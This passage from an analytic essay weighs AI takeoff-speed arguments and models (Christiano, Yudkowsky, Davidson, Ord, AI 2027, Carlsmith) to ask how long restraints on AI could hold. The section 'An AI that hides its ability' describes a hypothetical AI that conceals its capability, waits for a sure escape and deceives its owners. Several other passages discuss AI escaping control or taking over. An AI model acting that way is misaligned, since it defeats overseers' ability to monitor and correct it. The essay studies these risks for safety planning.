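If Christiano's argument is right, big technological jumps should be uncommon, at least where many people are trying hard to make progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examines how common they have been. The researchers chose trends such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, projected each one from past data, and measured how many years ahead of the trend each advance arrived.

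For example, suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, it reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity "substantial" if it was more than ten years, "large" if it was at least a hundred, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

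| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a substantial discontinuity | 20 |
| Trends with a large discontinuity | 15 |
| Trends with a discontinuity both large and robust | 12 |
| Events that caused those large, robust discontinuities | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. Compared with the same weight of TNT, explosives had gone from half as powerful to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

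The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is at best a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in general. Some of the data were poor, and many decisions required judgement. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years. This mildly supports Christiano's case, but the sample is only two trends.

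Ten years is also a generous allowance for judging whether a restraint will hold. If the useful window covers three years of normal progress, a four-year jump could skip it entirely and still be too small for the researchers to count. Grace mentions that chess programs were about four years ahead of their trend at one point in 2008, but she does so to show how smooth the trend was, and for most purposes she is right.

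Several of the jumps came from crossing a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record ocean liners. The speed and range of planes had both been growing for 16 years, but their speed did not affect the Atlantic record until their range was long enough to cross it. Escape from a restraint could work the same way if it takes several skills at once. Each skill might improve smoothly, and the AI would still go from no chance of escape to a good chance when it gained the last one. Someone tracking the separate skills could see this coming, as Grace thinks people could have foreseen the jump that intercontinental missiles made.

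She also noticed that discontinuities tend to accompany sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had such changes, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, people whose restraint has just failed after a discontinuity should expect less time than before to test its replacement.

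### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump came from evolution. As Astral Codex Ten presents it, the number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and about fourfold again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. AI developers might likewise enlarge their systems repeatedly with modest results, until another increase of the usual size produced a system able to conquer the world.

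Alexander estimated how long AI might take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. Chimpanzee-like ancestors evolved into humans in about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about a year. He called the comparison very forced, and it is hard to see why the two histories should be proportional. But if AI did make that jump in a year, and chimpanzee-level AI was of little use, people would have hardly any time to get valuable work out of a restrained system before it reached human level.

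Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build on one another's knowledge. Small changes might have made them much better at all three but would have done little for an individual chimpanzee's survival, and evolution doesn't select for traits that only help distant descendants. AI developers, however, want useful systems from the start, so they should find such changes early and progress should be smoother. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it opens a sales department, when its sales shoot up overnight. Few companies that care about profit would wait that long.

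In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo split this answer into two questions. The first was whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and the second was whether humans will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He put the chance of a yes at 50 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second, and stressed that both figures were rough.

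He doubts the first because culture may not be much use until an animal is already clever. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through 20, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives. Near-perfect copying makes it survive far longer. If this is why culture took off so late, the jump came from the nature of intelligence and could happen again in AI, whatever developers aim for. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

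On the second question, Ngo points out that AI researchers have overlooked big ideas before, as when the field dismissed neural networks after a critical book about them. He adds that developers don't design modern AI in detail. They set up a training process that does most of the designing, and they don't understand the results very well. They may also fail to specify the abilities they want, and training could then miss important ones for much the same reasons that evolution did. Growing computing power could make this worse, because researchers who find a missing idea late will have much bigger machines to run it on, which is another form of the overhang.

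In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and concluded that Ngo should think Christiano's answer 85 per cent likely to fail. Ngo replied that the argument had become so detailed that it left out most of what mattered, and he moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought Ngo had missed the point. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence and culture at all, so Ngo couldn't conclude that it was bad at selecting for them. Shah compared himself to a physicist who learns abstract algebra late and picks it up quickly, which shows only that he had been studying something else before.

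Shah's point explains why AI need not repeat the human jump, but it doesn't rule out a repeat, and Yudkowsky stressed that possibility in his reply to Christiano. Evolution shaped the human brain for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet that brain turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky took this to show that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can produce a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Alexander concluded that neither side should rely much on the comparison.

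Christiano's answer implies that smooth progress in an AI's paid work is weaker evidence about its restraints than it first appears. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as writing that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Developers optimise AI for usefulness, and few customers pay for skill at getting out of a restraint, so usefulness might rise smoothly while that skill jumps. Smooth progress is still some evidence, because customers do pay for programming and planning, which would also help an AI to escape.

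### Smooth trends and abrupt effects

In 2021 Yudkowsky granted that AI might well improve smoothly on some measure, but doubted that it would be a measure anyone cared about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in only a minor paper, but the same rate of growth transforms society in the year the AI goes from 66 to 200.

One of Alexander's readers pointed out that language models' ability to predict text had improved along a fairly steady trend. The writer Gwern replied that people could not tell from the trend at which score a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people could identify the important thresholds on such a curve only if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets.

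Christiano called this objection "totally bogus". If text prediction was the wrong measure, Yudkowsky could name a better one, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and Christiano would predict gradual progress on that too. This is a fair challenge to someone who predicts sudden jumps but won't say where. It doesn't help much with restraints, though, because people need to know how close an AI is to the restraint ceiling. Income and test scores may rise steadily without showing where the ceiling is, and an AI just below it could earn almost the same amount as one just above it.

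Yudkowsky also listed inventions with no useful predecessor. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo was far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano thought such leaps happened mainly in fields where few people were investing, and expected far fewer of them once companies were spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI. Yudkowsky answered that even in a crowded field, the decisive prototype may come from an area nobody else is working on.

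### Regulation and missing warning signs

Yudkowsky also objected that regulation could hide AI's economic effects. He thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, because carmakers need government approval to sell one. Useful AI could then exist for years without noticeably raising economic output. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that it was unlikely that every country would forbid this.

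If Yudkowsky is right about this, Christiano's test could fail even though people had years to work with moderately strong systems. Developers can study a self-driving car's AI, for example, without permission to sell the car. But the public and politicians would get less warning, which would weaken legal restraints more than those a developer can apply in its own laboratory.

In a more important concession, Christiano said he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. A ban on such work is itself an external restraint, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that a ban could make a later takeoff faster. Lifting the ban in steps would reduce that danger.

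### An AI that hides its ability

Yudkowsky's objection about deception bears most directly on restraints. In the example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity but thinks it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do it. Its IQ doubles every six months, so its best plan is to behave well for a year and pretend to be less intelligent than it is. Progress seems to everyone else to have slowed down, until the AI suddenly no longer needs to hide.

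Suppose the AI is under a restraint that holds only up to an IQ of 400 (the scale is only illustrative). After six months the AI could escape, but it waits another six because escaping too early would expose it. Its owners see a full year without an incident and probably trust the restraint more than they did at the start. While the AI waits, a failed restraint produces the same record as a working one, so the owners can't learn from more quiet months which one they have.

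Failed attempts would be more informative, but a careful AI may not make any. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing would hold back until it was sure of concealing everything. Attempts would then not become gradually more common as ability grew, and the first one would succeed. This is a serious problem for Hanson's hope that near misses would come before any disaster.

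Astral Codex Ten gives no direct reply from Christiano to this point, but his main argument suggests one. An AI that deceives people badly and gets caught should appear before one that deceives them well. Yudkowsky accepted that the weaker AI would exist, "albeit perhaps only 2 hours earlier". He also expected it to avoid whatever its operators could detect, and he thought the operators would mistake this for good behaviour.

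Whether people can catch clumsy AI deceivers before skilled ones appear depends partly on takeoff speed. If ability doubles every six months, an AI with an IQ of 200 had a predecessor with an IQ of 100 six months earlier, so people had six months to catch the weaker one lying, compared with one hour if ability doubles every hour. Slow progress would not help if AIs became willing to deceive only once they were already good at it, and nobody in 2021 could rule that out.

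A steady trend would also give the owners a reason for suspicion. If they expected the AI to reach an IQ of 800 within the year and it still appeared to be at 200, it would be two doublings behind. They might decide that progress had stalled, as often happens in technology, but they would at least have something to investigate. Meanwhile, the AI would probably keep working at the level of an IQ of 200, if only to hide its real ability. The restrained system would still be useful that year, although its owners would be wrong about why it was safe.

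### Trial and repair, or one untested attempt

In 2018 Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff would give people some time to experiment with different approaches to safety, and policymakers some time to respond. He added that all this would happen within a few years, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared. In a later reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepted that people must succeed on the first "critical" try, meaning the first one where failure would be fatal. But he thought they could learn from experiments and failures before then.

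Both statements are about making AI safe in general, and mostly about getting its goals right. Christiano was not claiming that any particular restraint would hold for years. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that in a slow takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond, so they don't have to get everything right in advance. In a fast takeoff, he writes, they must rely on what they have already prepared, as Bostrom also thought.

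Christiano's view implies that developers can test a restraint on a weak system, repair it when it fails, and move on to a slightly stronger system. This works if the next system is not too much stronger and if the weak one really tests the restraint. In Yudkowsky's view, the first AI that seriously tries to defeat the restraint is also the first that can, so none of the earlier tests involved a serious attempt to defeat it.

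That is a strong reason not to trust a restraint just because it has worked so far, but it is not by itself a reason to rely on good goals instead. An AI's goals would be just as untested in a fast takeoff, and an AI that hides its abilities can hide its goals too. To favour good goals over restraints, Yudkowsky still needs his older argument that every restraint fails once an AI is capable enough, while good goals do not.

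Slow takeoff also has disadvantages. Alexander expects its outcome to depend on competition among many companies and governments, with plenty of chances to influence events but nobody in control. A restraint would have to work for all of them. In a fast takeoff, one team might control everything, and a careful team could apply its restraints without asking anyone. In 2018, a commenter suggested that slow takeoff might be more dangerous in some ways. Christiano agreed that neither kind was strictly easier, and said that some plans would work only in one or the other.

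Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus came close to agreeing, giving a 69 per cent chance that events would pass his four-year test. In an online comment, Christiano put the chance of fast takeoff by that test at about 30 per cent, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20 per cent. Some takeoffs that fail the test could still leave months to try out restraints and repair them, as the example of tenfold yearly growth shows. In the more extreme kind, a restraint would probably have to work the first time.

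## Models that estimate how long the takeoff will last, 2023 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued largely from past inventions and from evolution, so they had few numbers to disagree about. Starting in 2023, researchers built models that break takeoff into quantities, such as how much more computing power a stronger AI needs and how much AI speeds up AI research. Someone who disagrees with a model's estimate can say which number they would change. The estimates still range from months to more than a decade, and they often cover different parts of the takeoff.

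### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they gave it priority. The model therefore measures what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what firms use it for.

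Its central quantity is the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software quality, so the same chips provide twice as much of it when software becomes twice as good. Davidson guessed that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

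In the simplest version of the model, AI does not speed up research. Effective compute grows about threefold a year, so it takes eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. When Davidson modelled human investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, this rose to 12 years. Letting AI take over a growing share of the work on software and chips then cut it to five. He also ran the model many times with different inputs, and the median was about three years. This was lower partly because a very wide gap is impossible if human-level AI is fairly easy to build, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

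The feedback loop strongly affects the estimate, but so does uncertainty about everything else. In the middle 80 per cent of runs, the takeoff lasted from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, because he allowed for what the model left out. He gave a 10 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance to one of more than 20 years. Capability rises smoothly in the model, even in the shortest runs.

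Davidson thought the next step, from human-level AI to AI far better than people at nearly everything, would probably take less than a year. Software was already doubling in quality about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the research effort more than tenfold. In one of his rough examples, doubling the quality of software takes 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times what it took in 2023, because the easy improvements have gone. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the developer could run 100 million copies and finish the work in weeks.

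Many restraints would reach their ceilings before the estimated three years were over, leaving less time for safe work from restrained AI. Davidson believed that by the end of that period, AI could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. In a typical run, effective compute grew about 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings. If capability grew at the same rate, a restraint that worked for three doublings would last about ten months on average, and less towards the end. The model also can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, which people would need to know to estimate a restraint's ceiling.

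Sarma and colleagues point out that the output of Davidson's model depends mostly on uncertain guesses about how much research AI can automate, and how quickly. Nobody had systematically replicated the model or tried hard to find flaws in it. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, but Sarma and colleagues report that newer trend data put the central estimate for models of this kind at around 2030.

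In Davidson's model, takeoff is shorter as well as earlier if human-level AI is easier to build than he assumed. The gap between AI at the start of takeoff and human-level AI is then probably narrower. The largest training run would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so a developer could cross much of the gap by using a larger share. Under this model, people who expect human-level AI sooner because it looks easier to build should also expect less time to use restraints.

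### Software that improves itself

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help to produce more chips. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could plausibly run much faster than the other two. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether the software loop could keep accelerating without the other two.

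The answer turns on the returns to research effort. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out the equation that such models usually start from, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is higher when new ideas quickly become harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

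dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the growth equation behind Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. If λ is greater than β, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and if λ is smaller, each takes longer. Eth and Davidson concluded from past algorithmic progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

They also examined two bottlenecks. Training a new AI from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often uses a lot of computing power, which the software loop can't increase. They still thought a runaway loop was possible, because better algorithms have already made training and experiments more efficient, and AI might keep shortening both.

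The effect on a restraint depends largely on when it is needed. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, the first three doublings take 16 months, and if it falls short by 0.2, they take 21. Ten doublings take just under three years in the first case and ten years in the second. As with the 2008 equation, an explosion would mainly shorten the useful life of restraints on much stronger systems.

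Ord notes that A in these models stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in its intelligence. This could strain some restraints more than others. Isolation that contains one copy of a system might also contain a million, but people checking the work of a million copies will fall behind, even if no copy is smarter than before.

### AI 2027 and the view that bottlenecks persist

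In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, a leading company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecast behind it estimates how long human researchers would need for each step, then divides by how much AI speeds up the research. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes the work 25 times as fast, the step takes about five months.

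At the end of 2025 the group published a revised model that put fully automated coding several years later, mainly because AI now seemed likely to speed up research less before that point. This change delays the start of takeoff but doesn't by itself make it last longer. Sarma and colleagues also note that even a timeline as short as the one in *AI 2027* may be consistent with gradual takeoff.

Sceptics of a fast takeoff think a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence. Algorithmic progress might face diminishing returns, or the main obstacles might lie in hardware, data or theory that AI can't easily speed up. Critics reply that very capable AI could find ways round such obstacles. If the sceptics are right, external restraints would remain useful for far longer, but only if AI can automate research before it can defeat the restraints.

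### Ord and the time taken by each generation

Equations like the ones above treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design and train a new system before that system can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time taken by one trip round this loop the generation time, T. If each trip adds an amount f(A) that depends on current capability, then:

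A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), and trip n ends at time T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n)

In this model, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the trips shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. They fit if each trip takes half as long as the last, as the doublings did in the earlier examples. But if the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and capability never becomes infinite, however large the gain from each trip. Ord concluded that infinite capability in a finite time is harder to achieve than the economists' models suggest, and that growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is much more likely.

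Ord also thinks that generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better way of training takes months to develop, and new chip-making technology can take decades. Changing only the quick parts soon stops helping. He therefore sketches a takeoff that begins with steady exponential growth at a human pace and speeds up as AI shortens generation times. It then settles into faster exponential growth at a machine pace and finally levels off, perhaps well below the limits of intelligence.

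A minimum time for developing each generation of AI helps restraints on stronger systems most. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, the first takes six months to develop, and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. The first eightfold rise in capability takes ten and a half months. The next eightfold rise takes less than six weeks if development times keep halving, but three months if no generation can take less than a month.

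Long generations can also be harmful, because each may bring a larger jump. Suppose every generation takes six months and adds f(A) = A² to the current capability A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If systems become worth using at 50 and a restraint works up to 400, no system falls in that range, even though growth never becomes infinite. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could bring larger gains with each release and leave society no chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

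A forecast based only on doubling times doesn't account for how much capability grows with each loop. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it, but the second loop moves in bigger steps. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

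Ord adds that nobody can tell from growth over a limited period whether it will become infinite. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, this would count in many economists' models as growth that becomes infinite on a particular date. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. By Ord's formula, it would still rise eightfold in about six and a half months, and eightfold again in less than three more.

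Ord does not forecast how long a takeoff will last. He stresses that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. A restraint that would have been useful for three years would then be useful for less than four months.

### The estimates side by side

The last column mixes the published estimates with the illustrations above. Unless the table says otherwise, the illustrations assume that a restraint holds while capability rises eightfold.

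| Source | From | To | Length | What it leaves for restraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, up to human level | AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks by value | AI that could automate all of them | About 3 years (middle 80% of runs: 0.8 to 12.5) | About 10 months on average |
| Davidson, beyond human level | AI as good as professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI far better than people at nearly all of them | Less than a year | Little time to replace a restraint that fails |
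| Eth and Davidson | AI that does all AI research | No fixed end point | Depends on the returns to research | 16 to 21 months if the first doubling takes six |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | About 9 months | A few months at most for each restraint |
| Bottleneck view in Sarma and colleagues | AI that can fully automate research | Superintelligence | A decade or more | Possibly years |
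| Ord | Progress at a human pace | Capability levels off | No forecast | Under 4 months instead of 3 years, if progress is ten times as fast |

Davidson's three years and the nine months in *AI 2027* are closer than they look. Davidson starts counting when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, while *AI 2027* starts when AI is better than the best human programmers. The nine months are better compared with Davidson's second stage, which he also expected to take less than a year. Both forecasts differ more from the views of people who expect bottlenecks to hold AI back after it has automated research.

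### Tests and approvals

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, November 2026) covers how fast AI can act in the world as well as how fast it can improve. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that an AI developing new physical technology has to test its ideas, and that intelligence can't make every test quick. Luuk also argues that mandatory approvals slow a very intelligent AI proportionally more than a less intelligent one.

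Luuk simulated agents that search for useful ideas by testing them one at a time. Intelligence, β, affects only which idea an agent tries next. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, then:

chance that the next idea is useful = β + (1 − β) × r

An agent with β = 0.9 finds useful ideas up to nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1 when such ideas are very rare, but intelligence hardly helps when nearly all ideas are useful. Even a perfect agent has to wait for its tests, so it needed about 9 units of time when each test took one unit and about 900 when each took 100.

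Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In the digital setting, this cut the 0.9 agent's advantage over the 0.1 agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The stronger agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting takes up a larger share of its time. As a simpler example, suppose a project needs 100 days of work and ten approvals of three days each. An AI that works 100 times as fast finishes in 31 days instead of 130, which is only about four times as fast overall.

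An approval delay has an advantage over most restraints, because a three-day delay lasts three days however fast takeoff is. But the AI may be improving while it waits. If its capability doubles every week, it will be nearly 20 times as capable after 30 days of approvals, and may be able to get around them. The delay therefore helps only if people use it to check what the AI is asking for, or if the AI's own improvement also needs approval.

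Some of Luuk's results follow from how he set up the simulation. The ninefold limit is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and it would be 100-fold against an agent with β = 0.009. The agents can't invent quicker or more informative tests, as a clever experimenter might. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems and leaves out competition and knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

Luuk also accepts that the argument is weaker in purely digital settings, where tests can run at computer speed and there may be no independent approvals. This exception matters because the software loop is largely digital. He proposes requiring physical steps, such as keys and approval by several people, before critical digital actions. But he expects commercial pressure to remove these steps, since they make AI slower and less useful.

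### Whether delay makes the later takeoff faster

In 2001 Yudkowsky worried that a ban on AI research would leave an overhang of computing power and so make a later takeoff faster. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used a similar argument for moving ahead. He thought the safest combination was human-level AI fairly soon, followed by a slow takeoff. He argued that starting soon should leave less spare computing power to fuel a sudden rise in AI capability, and might also make it easier for companies to coordinate.

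This argument assumes that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, and there are good reasons to think so. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* points out that safety research should be especially valuable on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Hanson's reasons for waiting until there are concrete systems to work on also support this assumption.

A pause before takeoff may be worthwhile even if it shortens the takeoff. Suppose everyone stops training stronger AI for five years, while computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. When the pause ends, developers can immediately use four times as much computing power for the same money. If capability follows computing power, and the window for useful work with restrained AI would have lasted three doublings of three months each, this jump skips two of them. The pause therefore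 adds five years before takeoff but removes six months of work with restrained AI. It does more harm than good only if a month in the window is worth more than ten months before it. That may be true for testing restraints, but it is less likely for treaties or theoretical research, which need many years.

A longer pause could do more damage. After a ten-year pause, the leap would be sixteenfold, enough to skip the whole window, so people might get no useful work from a restrained system before it could escape.

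One reader who discussed the case in 2023 guessed that better algorithms and better hardware matter about equally, so a six-month delay now would mean losing about three months later. This loss is much larger than in the example above because the estimate assumes that progress after the delay is no faster than before. In a fast takeoff, the same hardware improvement replaces fewer months, though each of those months may be more valuable.

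Several people objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff. If the speed depends mostly on the technology, and a new idea could set off a hard takeoff at any time, hurrying leaves less time to prepare. Others pointed out that governments could slow hardware as well as research, since advanced chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries. A delay that covered both would create a much smaller overhang.

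Hurrying AI development may use up today's spare chips but also create a new overhang, because it can attract enough money to make many more chips before takeoff. In Davidson's model, investment in research, chips and training rises as AI becomes more valuable. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the largest technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

Davidson's model links slow takeoffs with early ones. For a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a takeoff two years shorter goes with human-level AI arriving about three years later, because in a slow takeoff, useful but weaker AI appears early and speeds up the research that follows. This link doesn't support hurrying. Both the early date and the slow takeoff come from how the technology develops, so a company that reaches the same technology sooner won't necessarily get a slower takeoff.

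Limits on how fast AI may improve would deal with the overhang more directly than hurrying or waiting. Ord lists monthly speed limits and enforced pauses at set levels of capability among the possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement. Under a limit of one doubling every three months, the fourfold leap after a five-year pause would take six months, and people could test their restraints on the intermediate systems. But every developer with enough chips to make the leap would have to obey the limit, and a longer pause would probably mean more such developers.

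## Using restrained systems to prepare for stronger ones

A speed limit or a better restraint gains time, and the value of that time depends on how people use it. By the 2020s, some researchers hoped that restrained AI would do much of the work of preparing for stronger AI. If it can, a restraint that lasts only two years might still have a permanent benefit, such as a reliable way to give later systems good goals.

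### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them handle the next, more capable AI safely. The second loop has to keep up with the first or slow it down. If AI speeds up capability work while safety work still depends on human labour, capability will probably get too far ahead.

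Carlsmith thinks the most important job for restrained AI is alignment research, which studies how to give AI the goals its developers intend and how to oversee it. AI could also secure the world's computers, watch for rogue systems and develop defences against biological weapons, all of which would limit what an escaped system could do. Forecasting is a promising use because people can score forecasts against events. AI might even help rival governments negotiate a slowdown and check that everyone keeps to it.

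Some of this work would outlast the restraint. If AI helps to prove that a piece of software is free of certain flaws, the proof still holds against a cleverer attacker. Monitoring by a restrained AI is less durable, because a much stronger system might get past it.

All this would have to happen in Carlsmith's "sweet spot", the range in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet take over. In his rough five-step plan, people reach this range or create it with better countermeasures, stay there as long as possible, get the systems to do useful safety work, and do an enormous amount of it. The fifth step is that things are then, "hopefully", a lot better. If each of the first four steps independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all four worked would be about 41 per cent.

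The range may differ from job to job. AI might be able to help with negotiations well before it can do alignment research, so some preparation could start early. Carlsmith also suggests that if people can manage only a limited pause in AI development, they should probably save it for the sweet spot, when AI can make the best use of the time. He is unsure about this, because practice with early pauses might make later ones easier. People may also doubt that developers who plan to race ahead and pause at the last moment will actually pause. Systems in the sweet spot are already close to being able to take over, and the countermeasures may be all that stops them.

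### Whether restrained systems are too weak to matter

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to change the outcome. Building a sponge is safe, for example, but it doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He expects five more groups to have the ability to do so within two years of the first. He concludes that the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

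Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. He doesn't propose this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power he thinks is necessary. Unless people can already stop all their rivals without AI, they need an AI that can work out things they could not, and he thinks any AI able to do that is dangerous unless its goals are good. On this view, no AI is both capable enough to perform a pivotal act and safe without good goals, whatever the takeoff speed.

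By then Yudkowsky was relying less on speed than he had in 2008. In discussions from late 2021 that MIRI collected, he said AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, because simple systems had gained general skills without improving themselves. He guessed that this period would last less than five years and wasn't sure it would help. Hanson and Christiano could have accepted a period of a few years, so the disagreement was now about what people could achieve in it.

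In the same discussions, Richard Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the most dangerous jobs to give it, since the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would have been much happier using AI for mathematics. He said he would turn to that at once if a computer-checked proof of some theorem could save the world, but he knew of no such theorem.

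Ngo expected AI to become better than people at many kinds of science while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals of its own, because developers would train it to do science. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could become skilled at research without also gaining the skills to escape. In *AGI Ruin* he compares separating such skills to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If he is right, an AI would become better able to escape as it became more useful. However, research and escape differ in many ways, while a car's colour makes no difference to driving it, so the comparison assumes much of what he needs to show.

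Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a rogue AI could otherwise use to grow. None of these has to be decisive alone. Carlsmith calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

Flying became very safe in much this way, through many separate improvements. But airlines learned from crashes, and Yudkowsky worries about an AI disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Improvements in AI safety also have to protect people from the least careful developer. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that humanity's survival depends on what every developer can handle safely, so one careful company isn't enough.

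How strong the restrained AI must be depends largely on what would count as enough protection. If protection requires something like destroying every chip, Yudkowsky is probably right that no AI weak enough to be safe could manage it. An international agreement to restrict powerful computers would require much less from AI, perhaps just good evidence of the danger and a reliable way to check compliance. Christiano admits that such an agreement would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its probability is much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances.

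Christiano also expects AI to be useful for alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous. It should first help with research in small ways, by suggesting ideas and finding faults in them. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, he thinks it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Recursive self-improvement would then shorten the time alignment work needs as well as the time left before AI becomes dangerous.

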